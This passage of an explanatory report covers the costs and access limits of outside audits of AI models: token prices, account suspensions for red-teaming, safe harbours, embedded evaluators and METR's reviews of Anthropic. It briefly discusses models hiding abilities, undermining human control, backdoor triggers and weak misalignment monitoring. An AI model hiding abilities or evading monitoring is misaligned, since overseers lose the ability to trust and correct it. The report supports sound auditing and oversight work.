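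Successive halving worked better. It gives every agent set-up the same amount of money for testing, drops the worse half, and tests the survivors again. Testing all 34 set-ups on all 48 problems cost $5,399.89, while halving made an acceptable choice 80% of the time for $353.62. That calculation assumed the auditor knew the cost of each task in advance. With a quarter of the full budget, halving found the best set-up only 60.5% of the time.

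Successive halving could help an auditor who has to try many prompts or agent designs to find the one that brings out a model's best performance. The winner then needs a fresh test, because it may have won partly by luck. Successive halving doesn't reduce the cost of testing one fixed agent.

### Cheaper tokens and longer tasks

When Anthropic replaced Claude Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 in September 2026, it cut the price of cached input by 75%, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). It then lowered every price by a fifth with Fable 5.2. With the same token counts as above, the agent test would have cost $5,559 on Fable 5, $4,265 on Fable 5.1 and $3,412 on Fable 5.2, a fall of 39% between June and November.

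Anthropic's *Pricing* listed the cheapest current Claude model at $1 per million input tokens on 4 October, and by 25 November its successor cost $0.10. An auditor can use such a model as a grader if it is accurate enough, but cannot replace the audited model with a cheaper one. Older models do not necessarily get cheaper. Claude Opus 4.1 still cost $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens in November, so the agent test would cost $8,339 on it, more than four times as much as on Opus 5.5.

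Token budgets have grown faster than prices have fallen. AISI raised its budget per attempt from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, which makes an attempt that uses the whole budget up to 20 times as expensive. Prices would have to fall by 95% to offset that. A 39% cut offsets only a 1.6-fold increase.

Each time a task doubles in length, it also needs 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. If the longest tasks that models can finish double in length every four months, the tokens needed for one attempt grow by a factor of 1.8 to 2.4 in five months. The Fable price cuts would have offset most but not all of the increase at the low end of that range.

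Some models also cost more per token for long prompts. Claude Haiku 5.5 costs five times as much per token for requests over 100,000 tokens, even if most of the prompt is cached. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a surcharge of 100% on input and 50% on output for prompts over 272,000 tokens. An agent that carries a long history can therefore become much more expensive towards the end of a run.

Producing an explanation or asking a set of short questions is already cheap, so lower prices mainly let the auditor do either more often. Testing the limits of an agent is likely to stay expensive.

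## Interviews, rules and agreements on access

An auditor who can afford an audit still needs the provider's permission to run it. The provider decides who may open an account, which requests break its rules, how fast the account can send requests and when to close it. An outside auditor also needs the developer's cooperation, or a law that compels it, to see anything beyond the model's answers, such as internal test results.

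### What researchers ran into in 2024

For *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, Harrington and Vermeulen (2024) interviewed outside researchers and compared the policies of six developers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Cohere, Inflection and Midjourney. They worked at the consultancy AWO, with support from the Mozilla Foundation, and did most of the research in March and April 2024. Many of the details will have changed since.

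Cost was one barrier. Free chatbots limited how many prompts a person could send, so researchers who needed thousands of answers had to use commercial APIs, which get expensive at high rate limits. The image generator Midjourney had no API, so researchers had to use its paid application.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere and Inflection let researchers apply for subsidised API access. Applicants had to describe themselves and their project. Anthropic reviewed applications about every four weeks and OpenAI took four to six weeks, but how they chose among applicants was somewhat unclear. During a six-week wait between a pilot test and the main audit, a model has about a 9% chance of changing, based on the rate of suspected changes that Chauvin and colleagues measured on live endpoints.

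Some credits also came with limits on what researchers could study. The National AI Research Resource pilot, a US government programme, gives researchers based in the United States access to resources donated by companies. OpenAI gave it $1.25 million in API credits for work on safety, evaluation and social impact. Anthropic also gave credits, but researchers could not use them to study model safety.

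Harrington and Vermeulen worry that developers who run their own access programmes can favour research that suits their priorities or poses less of a commercial threat. Credits from a developer make an audit affordable, but an auditor who will need more next year has a reason not to upset that developer. Harrington and Vermeulen therefore recommend that an independent body run an access programme.

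Researchers also had trouble finding out exactly what they were testing. Google offered stable, clearly labelled versions of Gemini and announced when it would withdraw them, but most of the six developers were less open. Even when a model is fixed, the provider can change the filters around it. Filters in OpenAI's image generator Dall-E and Google's Gemini added words to users' prompts to make pictures of people more diverse. If a provider adds such a filter halfway through an audit, the auditor will have tested two different systems under one version number.

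### When an audit looks like an attack

To find out whether a chatbot will give dangerous answers, an auditor has to send requests that the provider's rules forbid. All six developers banned attempts to generate harmful content, and all except Cohere said they monitored users in some way. Monitoring systems can't distinguish a safety researcher from a criminal using the same technique.

Harrington and Vermeulen cite Longpre and colleagues, who found that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts used for public-interest research. Midjourney closed several paid accounts without a refund after researchers tested whether its model would produce images that might infringe copyright. OpenAI let suspended users appeal, but few developers had adequate appeals processes.

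Suspensions seemed rare. But a small risk per query adds up in a long audit, by the same formula that gives the chance of hitting a rare trigger. If each forbidden request has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting the account suspended, an auditor who plans to send 30,000 of them has a 95% chance of losing the account before the end. The real risk may be higher or lower, since a provider probably looks at patterns across many requests, and a large automated audit is conspicuous. A suspension also leaves gaps in the results. If the auditor has saved the most sensitive subject for last, the report will have no results on it, which is another reason to send the questions in random order.

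Developers can exempt outside testers from bans and low rate limits. For a public red-teaming event at the hacking conference DEF CON in 2023, Anthropic, Google, Cohere and OpenAI provided special APIs with high rate limits and no bans for forbidden prompts. To prevent abuse, participants worked on secure laptops and followed a process for disclosing what they found.

Auditors may also face legal risks. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation, and lets companies sue people who do. Longpre and colleagues argue that people who test models could be at risk of both. Several decisions have narrowed that risk:

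- In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a court ruled that researchers did not break the Act by using fictitious accounts to test whether online algorithms discriminate.
- In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that someone with legitimate access to a database does not break the Act by using it for an improper purpose.
- In 2022, the Justice Department said that it would not use the Act to prosecute people who are solely doing good-faith security research.

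On this reading, an auditor who sends forbidden prompts through an authorised account has broken only the terms of service. Harrington and Vermeulen consider this arguable but unsettled, and say that the uncertainty discourages research. European law is little clearer. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act encourages member states to adopt guidelines against prosecuting security researchers, but does not protect them comprehensively.

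A company can reduce the doubt with a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow agreed rules. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic had explicit safe harbours for good-faith security research, but it was unclear whether any of the six developers extended one to safety research. A researcher who reported a way to steal customers' passwords could therefore have had more protection than one who reported that a chatbot explains how to make a weapon. A company that promises not to sue can still close an auditor's account, so the auditor also needs a promise that the account will stay open.

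Some of the most efficient audits resemble attempts to copy a model. Yan and Zhang's method for linear classifiers saves queries by locating the boundary between approvals and rejections. Anyone who knows that boundary can reproduce the classifier's decisions, so a provider that watches for copying would have good reason to flag such an audit. Random sampling looks less suspicious but can take many more queries.

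### Wider access for a few evaluators

At least one kind of access has narrowed for ordinary API customers. In 2024, OpenAI returned the probabilities of likely tokens, but O'Reilly reports that the company returns none for its GPT-5 models.

A few evaluators now get much more access than an API account provides. METR says on its website that AI companies have given it access and tokens for its evaluations and research. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (September 2026), Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm would work inside Anthropic with access comparable to an employee's. They will be able to observe models during training, follow decisions about how to build and deploy them, and talk to staff.

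The next month, Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving similar access to a team from METR. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team has six members and uses company equipment in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic has also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators.

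These arrangements are new, and Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to pay for their work. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself will pay Accenture, although it says that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic also says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. A large contract with that company makes it harder for an evaluator to avoid such dependence.

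These agreements do not help a university group or a charity that has only an API account. It still has to pay for its queries or apply for credits, and it can lose its account.

### How METR describes the limits of its evidence

METR's recent reviews of Anthropic begin by stating what the reviewers saw and what Anthropic could remove. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say they relied solely on Anthropic's internal risk report from August 2026 and call their review relatively lightweight. METR had agreed to do the review before it got employee-like access. Anthropic had the right to veto publication and redact any part. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions while Anthropic was checking the text.

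An outside review can therefore involve no queries to the model. Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models low as of July. They based this more on the models' limited capabilities than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An auditor with only an API account could not have discovered that, because the monitoring takes place inside the company.

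In November, METR published two documents based on much wider access. For the *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report and extensive other data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

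The companion piece, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. But METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which readers cannot judge for themselves.

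Wider access therefore gave METR more information but made its work harder for outsiders to check. In a black-box audit, the auditor sees only the model's answers but can publish every prompt and setting, so anyone with an account can repeat the test while the model is still available.

Evaluators can also state the period their evidence covers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, gives its assessment window as 16 February to 16 March. The assessment would not cover a model that one of these companies started using in April.

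### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks to assess those risks and test the models, including by red teaming. Harrington and Vermeulen criticised the Act in 2024 for not spelling out minimum conditions for outside scrutiny. Since August 2026, the European Commission has also had the power to evaluate models itself. It can appoint independent experts to do this and request access through an API or other technical means, including access to source code.

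Companies can help to show that they comply with the Act by signing the EU's Code of Practice. Under its safety and security chapter, signatories agree, with some exceptions, to have independent external evaluators test models that pose systemic risks. The chapter calls for adequate resources, but neither it nor the Act sets a number of queries or a computing budget. An auditor who thinks 1,000 queries are too few therefore cannot cite a legal minimum.

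The US state of Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier AI developers from 2028. The amount of testing will depend partly on the auditor, since reviewing a company's documents and running agents for a month could both count as independent scrutiny.

European law already gives auditors in other fields access to more than test results. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) cites the Digital Services Act, which requires audits of very large online platforms and gives the auditors access to source code and all relevant data. Outside assessors of high-risk medical devices often review algorithms and training data.

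The Digital Services Act also lets researchers request data from very large platforms. The research groups AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics have used it to ask Microsoft how the public uses its chatbot Copilot. Data like this would help an auditor estimate how often users run into a known failure. In 2024, none of the six developers in Harrington and Vermeulen's study shared information about usage trends.

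### Would unlimited queries be enough?

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit, and several of their reasons would still apply if the auditor could make unlimited queries. An auditor who sees only the final answer cannot tell whether the model refused a request or a separate filter blocked it. An auditor without access to the training data may not know that it included the test questions. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

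Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have access to information outside the model, such as documentation, training methods and the results of internal tests. This helps auditors decide what to test and find the cause of a problem. Tlaie and Farrell take a similar view, and say that current outside evaluations mostly amount to asking a machine whether it is safe.

An auditor can measure a gap in approval rates from the outputs alone, and seeing the model's internals added little in Goyal and colleagues' tests. The case for deeper access is much stronger when the auditor wants to know why a model behaves as it does, or whether it is hiding an ability.

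Access to the internals does not settle such questions by itself. Some of the tools Tlaie and Farrell list were new, and researchers had tried one, which traces gender bias, only on smaller language models. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems would try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on them. In Cotra's view, companies do not yet make structured, standard claims about risk that an auditor could cleanly verify or refute.

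Developers have reasons to keep their models' internals closed. Anthropic says that some information about its safety work could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of its computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Tlaie and Farrell, who want more access, acknowledge that remote evaluation creates opportunities for model theft and tampering, including by governments. Harrington and Vermeulen cite research showing that outsiders can work out a model's final layer, though not the deeper ones, even from the raw scores behind token probabilities.

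The length and purpose of the tests have caused disagreements too. In 2024, when the UK's AI safety institute was seeking access to models before their release, developers asked for more detail on how it would test them, how long this would take and how it would give feedback. They also reportedly feared setting a precedent for other countries.

Other objections may be more self-interested. When Google lobbied the EU over a draft of the AI Act in 2021, it said there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than access to its source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

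### Forms of access between the extremes

Developers can give auditors more access than a plain API allows without handing over the weights. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box access", in which an auditor can run any analysis on the model but cannot copy its weights. The developer could provide this through a special API or in a secure room, with contracts that forbid leaks.

In early 2025, Tlaie and Farrell thought on-site testing was the best format but not yet feasible, so they focused on protecting remote tests with measures such as secure enclaves (protected areas of a processor). METR's move into Anthropic's offices shows that on-site work is now possible for at least a small team. But employee-like access may not include the model's weights, since a company may keep those from most of its employees.

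Each form of access reduces the cost of some tests and leaves others unchanged. These examples use figures from earlier sections where possible:

| Extra access | Task | With ordinary queries | With the extra access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of likely tokens | Score a multiple-choice test to within about 1.8 points | 3,000 questions | 1,000 questions |
| Probability of a text the auditor supplies | Measure the chance of one exact answer that appears once in 10,000 attempts | About 100,000 queries | 1 query |
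| Gradients | Estimate how much each of 50 words affects an output | 51 queries | 1 query and 1 backward pass |
| Model and filter separately | Look for a failure that gets past both, once in 10,000 requests | 30,000 queries | About 300 tests of each |

The first row uses Miller's example, in which the probabilities reduce the variance in a score by two thirds, as long as the model answers without reasoning first.

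The second row shows the shortcut Jones and colleagues used in their forecasts. A model can word the same instructions in many ways, so the probability of one wording is only a lower bound on the chance of any harmful answer.

A gradient gives the rate at which an output changes as each part of the input changes. If the model turns a word into a list of numbers x, and replacing that word would change the list by Δx, the effect on the output f is approximately

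f(x + Δx) − f(x) ≈ (gradient of f at x) · Δx,

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. A single backward pass, which works through the model's calculations in reverse, gives the gradients for all 50 words at once. Without gradients, the auditor would have to query the original text and then 50 copies with one word changed in each. The saving comes at the price of accuracy, since the formula treats the model as a straight line near the input. It can be badly wrong for a large change, such as deleting an important word, and it does not give Shapley values.

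Gradients can also help an auditor search for triggers by indicating which changes to a prompt are most likely to bring out a behaviour. Casper and colleagues say that gradient-based attacks are more efficient than black-box ones and more reliable at finding unusual failures. However, gradients would provide little help in finding the cryptographic trigger in Srivastava's proof.

The last row assumes that the model gives a dangerous answer to 1% of test requests and that a filter stops 99% of those answers. The complete system fails once in 10,000 requests, so an auditor needs about 30,000 queries for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. With separate access to the model and the filter, the auditor needs about 300 requests to the unfiltered model for the same chance of finding a dangerous answer. The auditor can then send the filter about 300 dangerous texts from any source, with the same chance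 of finding one that gets through. The separate results apply to the complete system only if those texts resemble what the model would write and the two parts fail independently. If the filter tends to miss the answers that the model gives most readily, the complete system will fail more often than the separate results suggest.

Fine-tuning access is harder to measure in queries. It can replace a long search for the right prompt, because training on a few good examples may bring back an ability the model had hidden, as Jang and colleagues found. The auditor then has to train the model as well as test the result. In 2024, Harrington and Vermeulen found that many developers already offered fine-tuning through their APIs, but researchers often could not get base models (versions without some of the safety training) or test the filters separately. Testing a fine-tuned model also shows what someone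 could turn the model into, which may be very different from what customers get today.

None of these options shortens a long agent run by much. To find out whether an agent can complete a 20-hour attack on a network, an auditor still has to give it enough tokens and time to try.

### Proposed minimum conditions

Researchers have suggested what outside testers should be able to count on. Harrington and Vermeulen recommend subsidised API access, a fast appeals process for suspended researchers, a comprehensive safe harbour and stable, clearly labelled model versions. They also cite a proposal by Anderljung and colleagues about what evaluators need to see:

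- the base model
- other models in the same family
- the components of the deployed system, such as its filters
- background information about the model
- data from third parties on its effects
- the ability to fine-tune it

These conditions mostly specify the kind of access and leave the amount of testing open. Casper and colleagues add that auditors should disclose what access they had and what methods they used, because readers need both to interpret the result.

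Access is also of limited use if nobody can repeat the tests. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, considers evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests important alongside access. Repeating a test requires the developer to keep the tested version available after the first audit and someone to pay for a second.
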